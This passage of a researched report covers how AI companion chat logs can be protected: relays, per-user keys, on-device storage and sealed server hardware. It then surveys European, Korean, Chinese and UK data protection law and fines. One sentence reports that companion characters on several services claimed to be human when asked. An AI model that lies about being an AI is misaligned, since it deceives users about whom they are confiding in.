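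Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the system behind some of WhatsApp's AI features, which is designed to keep Meta from matching requests to users. The phone encrypts each request and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's IP address but can't read the request, and Meta receives the request without the address. The phone also presents an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user without revealing which one. Apple uses a similar relay and credential.

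Small mistakes can undo these protections. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a pre-launch audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that changes of encryption key could reveal who users were. If a server gives one person a key that nobody else has, any request made with that key must be theirs. Meta now has an outside company distribute the keys, which makes it harder to give one user a unique key. NCC Group found that timing could sometimes identify users of Google's relay. Google replied that this is difficult because many people use the relay at once.

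Neither method hides identifying details in the chat itself, such as Daniel Moreau's name in message C.

### Short retention and a key for each user

Deleting messages after 30 days needs no new cryptography, and by the earlier estimate a thief would get about 4% of a heavy user's two-year log. The operator can still read the last 30 days of messages, and a legal hold or a police preservation request can suspend the deletion.

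Giving each user a separate encryption key can help make deleted messages unreadable when copies survive in backups. The operator creates a key when someone signs up, encrypts that person's chats with it, and keeps the keys in a separate system. When the person deletes their account, the operator destroys the key.

Suppose the user who sent message B deletes their account on 1 March, and the operator keeps backups for 90 days. Without a separate key, a copy could remain readable until 30 May. With one, deleting the key on 1 March makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in the backups. Apple does something similar for whole servers. Each time a server restarts, its security chip creates new random storage keys and doesn't keep the old ones, so nobody can read data left on the disk.

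The method fails if the operator also keeps 90 days of key backups. It doesn't cover copies that the operator never encrypted with the user's key, such as the model provider's.

While the account is open, the operator's software needs the key to prepare every reply. Employees with access to the key system can therefore read the chats, and the operator can decrypt them for the police. The design protects the chats better from outsiders. The researcher who opened Chat & Ask AI's database would have found encrypted text if the company had used it and stored the keys separately. But encrypting the database would not have helped Chattee's users, whose messages leaked from a relay.

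### Keeping the history on the phone

An operator could also store no history. Meta's Private Processing servers keep nothing between requests, so the phone sends the conversation so far with each new message.

The phone could easily store the chat history. At 200 characters each, the 73,000 messages in the earlier two-year example would take up about 15 megabytes, roughly the size of a handful of photos. Giving the companion memory of past chats is harder, because sending the whole history with every message would be slow and expensive. The phone would have to search the history for relevant passages and keep the memory summary itself.

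The operator's server still receives readable text while it prepares a reply, unless another design prevents that. The safety of the history also depends on the phone, where Comeaux and colleagues found readable chats from four of the six apps they tested.

A user who loses their phone also loses the chat history unless it is backed up, but a backup can create another copy for others to demand. Activist Checklist's *WhatsApp Security Checklist for Activists* (2026) says that police can't get message content by subpoenaing Meta if the user hasn't turned on chat backups.

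### History that only the user can unlock

To make chats available on several devices, the operator can store them encrypted and leave the key with the user. PayPerQ, an AI chat service, does this with a passkey, a login credential that a device stores in place of a password. The user's browser derives an encryption key from the passkey and encrypts each message before uploading it. PayPerQ says that if it received a subpoena for the stored history, it could hand over only "scrambled bytes".

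Confer, an AI assistant from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, also encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and keeps, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*.

Users who lose their encryption keys can also lose their chat history. Services therefore offer ways to recover keys, but these can give the operator access to the logs again. X's encrypted messaging splits each user's key among three servers. Cryptography Engineering's *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* argues that if X controls all three without special hardware protection, it could probably rebuild anyone's key, for its own purposes or to comply with a warrant or subpoena.

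Users can check for this problem themselves. If someone who has lost every device can recover their old chats with only an emailed password reset, the operator has a way to read them.

Even if the key stays secret, it protects only the stored history. The model still has to process each new message in readable form, so a dishonest engineer could copy messages as they arrive.

### Processing chats in a sealed part of the server

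A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor meant to keep data hidden from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks the server's operating system and administrators from reading it. The phone encrypts each message so that only the TEE, where the model runs, can decrypt it.

A user can't see whether the server really works this way. Attestation is a method of proving it, by having the hardware sign a statement about which software is running. In Meta's system, it works roughly as follows:

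1. When the TEE starts, a security chip in AMD's processor calculates a fingerprint of its software. Changing one line of code produces a different fingerprint.
2. The phone requests a connection and includes a new random number.
3. The chip signs a report that ties together the fingerprint, the random number and the TEE's encryption key.
4. WhatsApp checks the signature against AMD's root key, which is stored in the app. It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the software's fingerprint in a log.
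5. The phone sends the message only if every check succeeds.

If Meta added code that saved a copy of every chat, the fingerprint would change. Meta would have to put the new version in the log, where researchers could ask to examine it, or phones would no longer connect. The guarantee is weaker for the models and their standing instructions, because Meta records their fingerprints but doesn't release them to researchers. On a companion service, the model could be instructed to draw out secrets.

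Apple promises to publish the software for every version of its system, and gives its staff no way to log in to a running server. A phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can read it, and Apple's systems choose those servers without knowing who the user is. Someone who broke into one server would get a small, random share of requests and couldn't target a particular person.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system in 2026 to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA and Intel hardware. For components there that could leak user data, Apple requires proof rooted in products from at least two independent manufacturers, rather than trusting the sealed hardware alone.

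Google's Private AI Compute handles tasks for Pixel phones, such as summarising recordings. The phone relies on a central Google service to approve the software instead of checking the signed report itself. Anderson and colleagues concluded that this protects users well from a rogue administrator, but that data could be exposed if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. They also think some such power is unavoidable, because Google designs the AI chips. At the time of the review, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the proofs.

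Confer also runs its models in a TEE, on open-source software that users can verify, according to Goodin's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* (2026). However, heise online could not establish which model the service used, as reported in its article *Confer*.

### Flaws in the sealed designs

The audit of Meta's system found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough to let attackers get around its privacy guarantees. Meta fixed them all, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

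One of the eight was that the attestation reports could be out of date. An attacker who had once stolen a TEE's private key could have replayed an old report from an ordinary computer and received messages meant for the TEE. The random number in step 2 prevents this, because an old report can't contain it.

Other weaknesses are in the hardware. Meta acknowledges that NVIDIA's H100 chip doesn't encrypt its main memory or the links between chips, and Meta relies partly on these being hard to tap. AMD doesn't promise protection against some side-channel attacks, in which an attacker running software on the same machine infers secrets from clues such as timing.

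The blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology but notes that its list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and argues that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. A hacker with a stolen password would find most hardware attacks very difficult. The company running the data centre, which may be the operator itself, is in a better position to try them.

The public log is also useful only if it works. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of Meta's log in May 2026 and found that 30 were still at their starting point and 10 had never been set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could check the system at the time, though TechRepublic notes that it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

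Some text leaves the TEE by design. When the model searches the web, it sends Meta a plain-text query of up to 100 characters, and Meta forwards it to a search company without the user's identity. Message B could easily lead to a search for "depression after HIV diagnosis". Users can see these queries and turn web search off.

An operator can also abandon a private design. Meta removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram chats on 8 May 2026, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta's confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026). Five days later, Meta launched Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI assistant through Private Processing.

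### Running the model on the user's device

If the whole model runs on the user's phone or home computer, the operator never needs to receive the conversation. Apple runs its model on the phone where it can, and points out that attackers have no central target when data is spread across people's devices.

The main limit on running a companion model on a phone is the model's size. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about four gigabytes of memory, which a good phone can manage. One with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes, which is too much. Apple and Google built their cloud systems because phones couldn't run the models needed for harder requests. A small model may be good enough for affectionate chat, but it would probably be worse than a large one at following a long, complicated relationship.

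Running a model at home also makes the user responsible for security. For example, the leaking role-play servers that UpGuard found probably belonged to individuals.

### The designs against six threats

The table applies only if the operator builds each design properly. The TEE row also applies only if nobody but the user can unlock the stored history, as with Confer.

| Design | Open database | Dishonest employee | Warrant served on the operator | Lawsuit | Sale of the company | Seized phone |
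|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names kept apart | Text leaks, without account names | Needs access to both databases | Operator can match them | Full log available | Buyer gets both databases | No help |
| 30-day retention | Last month leaks | Can read the last month | Last month, or more after a preservation request | Last month, unless a legal hold applies | Buyer gets the last month | Only if the app also erases its copies |
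| Key for each user | Scrambled text, if the keys are elsewhere | Can read chats with access to the keys | Readable until the key is destroyed | Readable until the key is destroyed | Buyer gets the keys too | No help |
| History only on the phone | No history to leak | Can copy new messages | No past chats | User may have to produce them | No past chats | Readable if police unlock it |
| Key held by the user | Scrambled text | Can copy new messages | Scrambled history | User may have to unlock it | Scrambled history | Readable if police unlock it |
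| TEE and user-held key | Scrambled text | Needs a flaw in the TEE | Scrambled history | User may have to unlock it | Scrambled history | Readable if police unlock it |
| Model on the device | No chats to leak | No access | No chats | User may have to produce them | No chats | Readable if police unlock it |

The protections in the lawsuit column are the weakest because an opponent can seek the logs from the user instead of the operator, as the spouse's lawyer would in the hypothetical divorce.

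Most of the designs also leave metadata, such as payment records and login times. Running the model on the phone eliminates login times if the app works offline, but not the purchase record.

If users held their own keys, the sale of Character.AI would give Smirks and Pangs the locked histories of about 163 million people, and only those who came back could open theirs. Returning users would keep the continuity that the company argues they need, and the buyer would not get the conversations of people who left years ago. But the buyer would also control the app and could release an update that copied each returning user's history once they unlocked it, so the sale order would still need to forbid that.

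### What companion services do

Apple, Meta, Google and Confer built their systems for general assistants and phone features. Companion operators publish so little about their servers that outsiders can't rule out that some use a similar design. Replika and Character.AI, the two best-known services, don't fit this design because they need readable chats for training.

Other services' encryption claims reveal little about who can read the chats. Muah.ai promised encrypted communication, but a hacker still read its prompts. Kindroid encrypted files on the phone, which resembled a design with a user-held key, but the key wasn't secret because the app stored the password on the phone too.

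Speed is a weak reason to avoid trusted execution environments (TEEs). In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) tested a private chat system that ran the model in a TEE on an NVIDIA chip and found that the added delay was negligible for large models.

Money may matter more. In *Confer*'s early months, members of a privacy forum said it charged $34 a month and limited the free plan to 20 messages a day. A companion user who sends 50 messages a day would need to pay. Confer's price covers much more than the cost of the TEE, so we can't tell from it how much privacy adds to the cost. Audits are also expensive, and few small companion companies could afford one like the Trail of Bits review, which took 12 weeks of work, or NCC Group's review of Google, which took 100 person-days.

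An operator that rents its model also depends on the provider to offer sealed processing. Anthropic has described a design that keeps data encrypted except while the model is processing it. An operator could instead run an openly available model in a rented TEE.

The biggest drawback for many operators would be losing other uses of the chats. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a comment on Apple's original design, points out that a company can keep a promise to retain no data when a model answers requests, but not when it uses those requests for training. Barczentewicz writes in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* that personalised advertising also becomes harder, though he thinks Meta was right to accept this. Character.AI, which now carries ads, might be less willing to do so.

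Incognito Chat would make a poor companion because closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes its context, so the AI starts each session with no memory of the user. Meta chose this design, since the phone could keep the history and send it again in the next session. Incognito Chat also launched without image uploads. It does use a large new Meta model, whereas earlier private features ran on smaller ones, according to Quartz (2026).

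### Unreadable chats and user safety

If nobody at the company can read a chat, nobody there can notice that a user is planning a murder or that a character is encouraging suicide. OpenAI's referrals to police depend on staff reading flagged conversations, and some of the families suing AI companies rely on chat logs as evidence. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told the BBC that WhatsApp's Incognito Chat could leave AI companies unaccountable for what their models say, according to Adomonline's *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot*. When Marlinspike agreed to bring Confer's technology to Meta AI, the security engineer Muffett predicted a "safety regulatory meltdown" in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*.

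One answer is to run the check on the phone. WhatsApp's Scam Alert looks for signs of fraud in encrypted chats without sending them to the company, according to Antipov (2026), in *WhatsApp научился ловить киберпреступников в зашифрованных чатах, не читая ни единого слова*. A companion app could likewise use a small model on the phone to recognise message B as a sign of distress and display a crisis line. Someone who wants to avoid the check could modify the app, but a person in distress has little reason to. If the app reported its findings to the operator, the operator would again learn part of the chat's contents, and a later update could widen what the app reports.

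Checks can also run inside the TEE. Google's system passes each reply through safety filters there before it reaches the user. Meta uses a second model to check its message summaries, and NCC Group (2025) included that model's instructions in another audit of Private Processing. Meta says it designed the system so that the company can't learn what such checks find, even from the amount of data passing between the models. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said Incognito Chat would refuse some questions or steer the conversation elsewhere, according to Paul and Singh (2026).

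For message B, these checks could do most of what OpenAI does now, which is suggest a crisis line and other help. They would do much less about someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A model can refuse to discuss an attack, but under Meta's design it can't alert a human reviewer, and the company can't ban a user for conversations it never sees. A service where sexual role-play is common would have the same problem with people who keep trying to create child abuse material.

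An operator could make an exception by having the software inside the TEE release a conversation to a reviewer when it meets a strict published test, such as containing a named target, a weapon and a date. Attestation would let researchers check that the server was running only that rule, which is more than OpenAI's users can check today. However, a vampire story could also meet the test. A government could press the operator to add other subjects, though the change should then appear in the software log.

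Users can also report conversations. WhatsApp lets people turn on reports of their Private Processing requests, and these reports contain the messages, the replies and the attestation data. On a companion service, a similar report could give a user good evidence of what a character had said. But WhatsApp leaves the reports off by default, and a report made after the messages have disappeared can't include them. A person planning violence also wouldn't report themselves.

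Disappearing chats are the main problem for families seeking evidence after a child's death, but an operator can make logs unreadable to itself without erasing them. If the history is stored on the phone or encrypted with a key the user holds, a parent who can unlock a dead child's phone can read it and take it to a lawyer. The parent can't get this evidence without unlocking the phone. An operator could reduce that risk by letting users leave a recovery key with someone they trust, although many people talk to a companion because they don't want anyone they know to find out.

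## How data protection law in Europe and Asia treats intimate chats

European law doesn't require operators to use any design that would keep them from reading chats, but it restricts what they may do with the chats they can read. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It also applies to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. South Korea and China have similar laws, and both have dealt with intimate chats more directly than European regulators have.

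### The three messages under Article 9

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data. Common grounds are the person's consent, a contract with them, and a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to their privacy. Article 9 also forbids the use of special category data, which includes data on health, sex life and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Contracts and legitimate interests are not among those exceptions. For a companion service, the only exception that fits ordinary use is the person's explicit consent.

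| Message | Special category data | Whose data | Consent the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the fantasy | Sex life | The user's | The user's |
| B, depression and HIV | Health | The user's | The user's |
| C, the affair | Sex life, perhaps sexual orientation | The user's and Daniel Moreau's | The user's and Moreau's |

Message A is probably special category data, even if an operator argues that it is only fiction. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the name of a Lithuanian official's partner was special category data because a reader could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. A log in which someone returns to the same fantasy every night supports a much stronger inference. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, Article 9 covers the whole batch. The small talk in a companion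 log would then get the same protection as message B.

Luka, the company behind Replika, made another argument to the Italian regulator in 2023. It said it did not collect special category data, because users shared such data spontaneously and had therefore explicitly consented, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that fined the company. This argument treats confiding in a character as agreeing to what the company does with the secret, but the user who types message B has made no statement about storage or training. In Replika's current policy, Luka also tells users not to share such data, so it can hardly claim their explicit consent to receive it.

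A valid consent request would not be hard to build. Before the first chat, the app could show a screen that lists health and sex life among the types of data it collects, states how long it keeps the data and asks for consent, with a separate checkbox for using chats to train models. Users would have to be able to refuse training and still use the app.

Norway's data protection regulator, which applies the GDPR, fined the gay dating app Grindr 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) in 2021 for passing user data to advertisers after making people accept the whole privacy policy to use the app. The regulator also held that merely being a Grindr user was special category data, and an Oslo court upheld the fine in 2024. On that reasoning, an account with a companion service built around gay characters would be sensitive even if nobody saw the chats.

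### What the law offers Daniel Moreau

Message C gives Moreau's name and department, so it is his personal data as well as the user's. The user probably breaks no rule by typing it, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity. That exemption doesn't cover the company providing the service. Replika's policy makes users responsible for notifying the people they mention, but a contract with the user can't remove the company's duties to Moreau.

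Read literally, Article 9 gives the operator no lawful way to store the sentence, because Moreau hasn't consented and none of the other exceptions fits. Every email provider and social network has the same problem, and regulators have mostly tolerated it. The Court of Justice was stricter in December 2025, when it held a Romanian advertising site responsible for an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court said the site should have checked before publication whether the advertiser was the woman herself or had her explicit consent. A private chat differs because the operator doesn't publish it, but a public character modelled on a real former partner would be much closer to the Romanian case.

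Moreau also has the right to be told about the data, to see it and to have it erased. The operator can skip telling him if that would take disproportionate effort, and tracing everyone whom users mention probably would. If he somehow learned of the log and asked for a copy, the operator would have to weigh his request against the user's privacy, because the copy would reveal the user's confession. He is best protected if the operator uses the sentence only for the conversation and deletes it soon.

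### Training, deletion and breaches

Purpose limitation means a company must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways that conflict with them. Luka told the Italian regulator that its legal basis was its contract with users for running the chats and legitimate interest for improving its model. To improve the model, it used reactions such as "love" or "meaningless", satisfaction ratings, and short snippets of the conversations that explained them. It said it shuffled the snippets and removed names, addresses and similar identifiers from them.

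Legitimate interest may be enough for a snippet about the weather. For messages A, B and C, the operator would also need an Article 9 exception, unless removing identifiers makes the text anonymous. It might do so for message B, since many people could have written it, but not for message C if the software missed Moreau's name.

In May 2025, a German appeal court in Cologne took a more relaxed view of sensitive data, letting Meta train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts under legitimate interest even though some would contain such data. The ruling is weak support for training on companion chats because the posts were public and Meta had left out private messages.

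If a user asks for erasure, the operator must act without undue delay and tell the user what it has done within a month, which it can extend by two months for complicated requests. The duty covers the memory summary and copies held by suppliers, except for records the operator needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. Replika's promise to delete profiles and memories within 60 days of account deletion would be hard to defend as the normal response to a simple request. The duty is harder to apply to trained models. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together EU national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that a regulator could in some cases order a company to retrain or erase it.

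The GDPR requires security that suits the risk, and gives encryption as an example. Article 25 also requires a company to build data protection into a service from the time it decides how the service will use data. A company that will handle special category data on a large scale must first carry out an impact assessment. These two duties give a company reason to consider the designs described earlier, such as keeping the history on the phone, before it has millions of chats.

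An operator must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell users without undue delay if the risk to them is high, as it would be if any of the three messages leaked with an email address. This duty to tell users doesn't apply if the thief can't read the data, so an operator that encrypted each user's chats with a separate key and kept the keys safe might not have to tell them.

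### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection regulator, Garante Privacy, blocked Replika on 2 February 2023 by ordering its developer, Luka, to stop using the data of people in Italy immediately (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). Journalists had tested the app and found that it gave children unsuitable replies. The regulator confirmed that sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Replika didn't block users even when they said they were under age. The order also criticised the privacy policy and listed Article 9 of the GDPR among the provisions breached.

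Luka cut off access from Italy. In June 2023, the regulator agreed to suspend its block on six conditions. Three were meant to keep children out, and one required Luka to let users report inappropriate replies. The other two required an updated privacy policy and an easy way for users to exercise their rights, including erasure.

In February 2024, the regulator opened formal proceedings, and Luka didn't respond. The decision of 10 April 2025 found three breaches, all judged by the state of the service on the day of the block:

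- Luka had not identified a legal ground for each use of data. Its policy named three grounds in general terms without connecting them to particular uses, and gave none at all for developing the model.
- The privacy policy was incomplete and misleading. It was only in English, it gave no retention period, and it didn't state that the service was for adults only.
- There was no age check, either at sign-up or during use.

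Garante Privacy's press release *AI* (2025) reports a €5 million fine against Luka Inc. Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc* (2025) ranks it 74th among 3,051 GDPR fines, so it was large for such a small company.

Chat data mattered less to the result than the size of the fine suggests. The first breach concerned Luka's use of conversations to develop its model without naming a legal ground. The regulator penalised that omission but left open whether legitimate interest could justify the practice. Article 9 was in the 2023 block but not in the 2024 charges or the final decision, so the regulator did not rule on Luka's theory that volunteering a secret amounts to explicit consent. The decision didn't order Luka to delete any chats or stop training on them.

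The block was mainly about age checks, which remained a large part of the final decision. The regulator's technicians found that a child could still sign up with a false birth date and then change it to the real one without losing access. Using a browser's private mode also bypassed the 24-hour wait after a failed age check. Luka had 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining ones in its privacy policy. The published decision omits the calculation of the fine, so people outside the case can't tell how much of the €5 million was for chat data and how much was for age checks.

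The order may still have helped users' privacy. In April 2025, the regulator complained that Replika's policy still gave no storage periods. The current policy sets them for chats and media.

The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model, including what types of data it uses and whether it anonymises them. The inquiry could answer questions that the first case left open, but the regulator has published no decision. Luka has also challenged the fine in court. The regulator's website listed the challenge as still pending in May 2026, and no ruling is known.

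A court might decide the appeal without ruling on how the law treats the chats. Luka had claimed that its EU base was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator responsible, but it named no Dutch company and supplied no documents. In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled on OpenAI's challenge to a €15 million fine that the same Italian regulator had imposed over ChatGPT, a general chatbot. The court annulled the fine almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026), which expects the ruling to affect cross-border AI cases across Europe.

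### The much smaller Character.AI fine

Italy fined Character.AI's developer €158,000 on 3 July 2026, after a 20-month investigation. The breached articles listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026) do not include Article 9 or the rules on security and legal grounds. The faults included an inadequate privacy notice, weak age checks, and delays in completing an impact assessment and appointing an EU representative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report. The company was losing about $8 million a month by the autumn, so the fine was less than a day's losses.

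The listed breaches include one of Article 14, which could matter to Moreau. That article requires a company to inform people whose data it got from someone else. The regulator may have meant people whose data was used to train the models. If it meant people whom users mention in chats, operators would have a duty that none of them appears to fulfil.

The same regulator fined Meta €805 million over Facebook in November 2026, according to Garante Privacy's *Facebook*. It is evidently willing to impose very large fines, but it has not yet found that a companion service mishandled special category data.

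### South Korea and the lovers' messages

South Korea's regulator decided the question that Italy left open. The Seoul company Scatter Lab ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, where people uploaded their messages with a partner from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, to find out how much the partner liked them. Scatter Lab then used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 users, to build Lee Luda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old female student.

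That is more than 15,000 messages per user, and in most conversations half the messages came from partners who had never signed up. Scatter Lab had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses from the training data. Luda's replies were drawn from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so a stranger could receive a line that a woman had written to her boyfriend. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021, within three weeks of its launch, after a scandal over its offensive remarks and the source of its lines.

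South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) in April 2021. The company had relied on its privacy policy, which users accepted by logging in and which mentioned "developing new services." The commission held that people seeking relationship advice could not have expected that phrase to cover a chatbot built from their messages. It also found that the company had handled information about people's sex lives without separate consent, had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent, and had posted some messages on the code-sharing site GitHub.

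By the same reasoning, many of the broad clauses in companion services' policies would also fail, because they too bundle training into the terms people accept at sign-up. But the penalty was a weak deterrent, at about 15 cents per user. A group of users also sued, and in June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded some of them between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (roughly $75 to $300), with more for those whose sensitive information was involved. Scatter Lab still makes chatbots, and its character app Zeta is now one of the most popular in South Korea.

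### China's rules for human-like AI

China is the only one of these places with data rules written specifically for companion services. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, and the final interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public emotional interaction.

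The measures use the term "interaction data" for what people exchange with such a service. Operators must protect it with methods such as encryption and access controls, and can't pass it to others without the user's consent or a legal basis. Users must be able to delete it. To train a model on sensitive personal information from the chats, operators need separate consent, which they can't obtain through their general terms.

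China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lists health data as sensitive, so message B clearly qualifies. The law doesn't list sex life, but it also covers any information whose leak could easily harm a person's dignity, so messages A and C should qualify too.

The rule on training reverses what Chinese apps were doing. Zhan and colleagues read the policies of three apps, dated between June and December 2025, and all three trained on chats by default. Nobody has yet published a study of whether the apps changed this practice after July.

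China's measures limit companies much more than the state. Chinese law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and the draft measures would have required large services to submit security assessments to the authorities. Under the draft, operators also had to have a person take over a conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide, and to reach a guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but it requires operators to be able to read every chat.

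### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds little protection for chat logs, because it leaves personal data to the GDPR. It sets no retention period for chats and doesn't list companions among the high-risk systems that face its strictest rules. It has banned some manipulative AI practices since February 2025, including exploiting a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover a character designed to extract secrets from a vulnerable user, but a violation would be hard to prove.

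Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required services to make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, describes asking several characters in November 2026 whether they were human. Characters on Character.AI, Nastia and Kindroid said yes. A clear notice on the screen may satisfy the Act despite such replies, but it wouldn't tell users that staff can read their chats.

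The Act also requires a service to tell people if it uses a system that recognises emotions from biometric data, such as the voice. This would cover a companion that detected sadness in a phone call, but not one that inferred it from the text of message B. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training material, and the official template has a field for whether it includes data from users. A user could therefore learn that a model was trained on chats, but not whether their own were included.

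### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission wants to cut companies' costs and make AI development easier in Europe. The European Parliament and the member states are still negotiating the data protection changes, so the current rules still apply.

| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Likely effect on companion services |
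|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Covers people whom someone could reasonably identify | Depends on whether the company holding the data could identify them | A model provider that gets chats without account names could say the GDPR doesn't apply to it |
| Sensitive data in AI | Needs one of ten exceptions | New exception for AI, if the company tries to avoid such data and removes what it finds | Small, if courts read the conditions strictly |
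| Ground for AI training | Legitimate interest, argued case by case | States that legitimate interest can cover AI, with an unconditional right to object | Easier to train on ordinary chat |
| Breach notice | 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | 96 hours, and only for a high risk | A leak of intimate chats would still count |

The exception for sensitive data is meant for companies that collect huge amounts of text and pick up some medical or sexual details by accident. If removing those details would take disproportionate effort, the company could keep them but would have to stop them from appearing in the model's output. A companion service invites people to confide, so it can't easily claim that it tried to avoid sensitive data. An operator could answer that it filters the chats before training, and a lenient regulator might accept that.

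Regulators are more worried about the change to the definition. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject it because it would narrow what counts as personal data. For companion users, the risk is greatest at the model provider, which may receive the full text of message C without knowing whose account it came from.

### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's main rules, including Article 9. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed some other rules but left explicit consent in place. It also lets ministers add kinds of sensitive data.

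The closest British case to a companion service concerned My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, particularly teenagers. It closed the case without a fine in May 2024, after Snap had done a fuller assessment. The office has been tougher about security. In June 2025, it fined 23andMe £2.31 million, about £15 per person, over a breach that affected 155,592 people in the UK. 23andMe was American and already bankrupt, so being foreign or bankrupt does not protect an operator from a penalty, although either can make the fine hard to collect.

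Phillips reviewed 71 contracts for home DNA tests, argued that many of their terms were open to challenge as unfair, and plans to do the same for companion services. Unfair-terms law could help where data protection law has been slow, because it applies to the contract itself, whether or not a message counts as sensitive.

### Consent buried in the terms

Users in Europe have strong legal rights, but the policies that Zhan and colleagues read mostly don't meet the standard for consent. Several services fall far short of explicit consent by treating continued use as agreement to new terms. Grok's terms for users around the world also fall far short, because they count a changed date at the top of the page as sufficient notice.

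These practices last because few cases test them. Regulators rely heavily on complaints and press reports, and companion users have good reason not to complain, since complaining about message A means showing it to an official. The Replika case began with journalists' tests, and the regulator still took 26 months to issue a fine. Luka's appeal has since kept the case open for well over a year.

The sale of Character.AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. German regulators agreed in 2024 that a company selling its business assets can transfer special category data only with the customers' explicit consent. On that view, the buyer would need consent from each German user before receiving their chats, but the contract in the US bankruptcy court is written as if no consent were needed. No European regulator has publicly tried to stop the sale.

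### Operators with no office in the region

Imagime Interactive, the Hong Kong developer of Chattee Chat, left its users' messages exposed for up to two weeks after Cybernews warned it on 5 September 2025. If the GDPR applied, the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach to regulators would have passed on 8 September. A company without an EU office has to notify the regulator in each EU country where affected people live, rather than a single regulator.

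A regulator would first have to prove that Imagime was offering the apps to Europeans, for example through prices in euros or descriptions in European languages. In Replika's case, Luka provided that proof when it wrote that it had blocked users in Italy, whereas Imagime did not reply to the researchers.

A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no money or staff in Europe. Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total, and France added a penalty for non-compliance. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it and isn't known to have paid. Hong Kong's own regulator could have acted against Imagime, but the territory's privacy law has no special category for intimate data, and in 2025 it didn't require companies to report breaches.

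Italy has at least tried to restrain another distant operator. Garante Privacy (2026) describes an order that temporarily restricts how a company in the British Virgin Islands uses personal data. The company runs Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people. The order's effect depends mostly on whether the company obeys.

App stores may be a better target, since Apple and Google do have offices in Europe. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to both companies as illegal content and asked them to consider removing it. Removal cuts off new users and payments, but it doesn't affect the chats already on the operator's server. A developer can also offer its app elsewhere, as Chattee's did.

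### Police demands

Data protection law doesn't stop police from obtaining chats lawfully. The GDPR lets a company hand over data when the law of an EU country requires it to, and a separate directive governs what police do with the data. That directive allows them to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary, but message B could easily meet that test in a murder inquiry.

Protection is somewhat better for phones. In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Austrian police had tried to unlock a man's phone over a parcel containing 85 grams of cannabis. It held that police need approval from a court or an independent authority before they read a phone's contents, except in urgent cases. But it refused to limit such searches to serious crime, so an investigation into a minor offence can still expose a companion log.

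The law on foreign demands for chat logs is less settled. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. An American operator, whose staff and servers are usually in the United States, may therefore have to break either American law or the GDPR when it receives an American warrant for a French user's chats.

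## How United States law treats intimate chats

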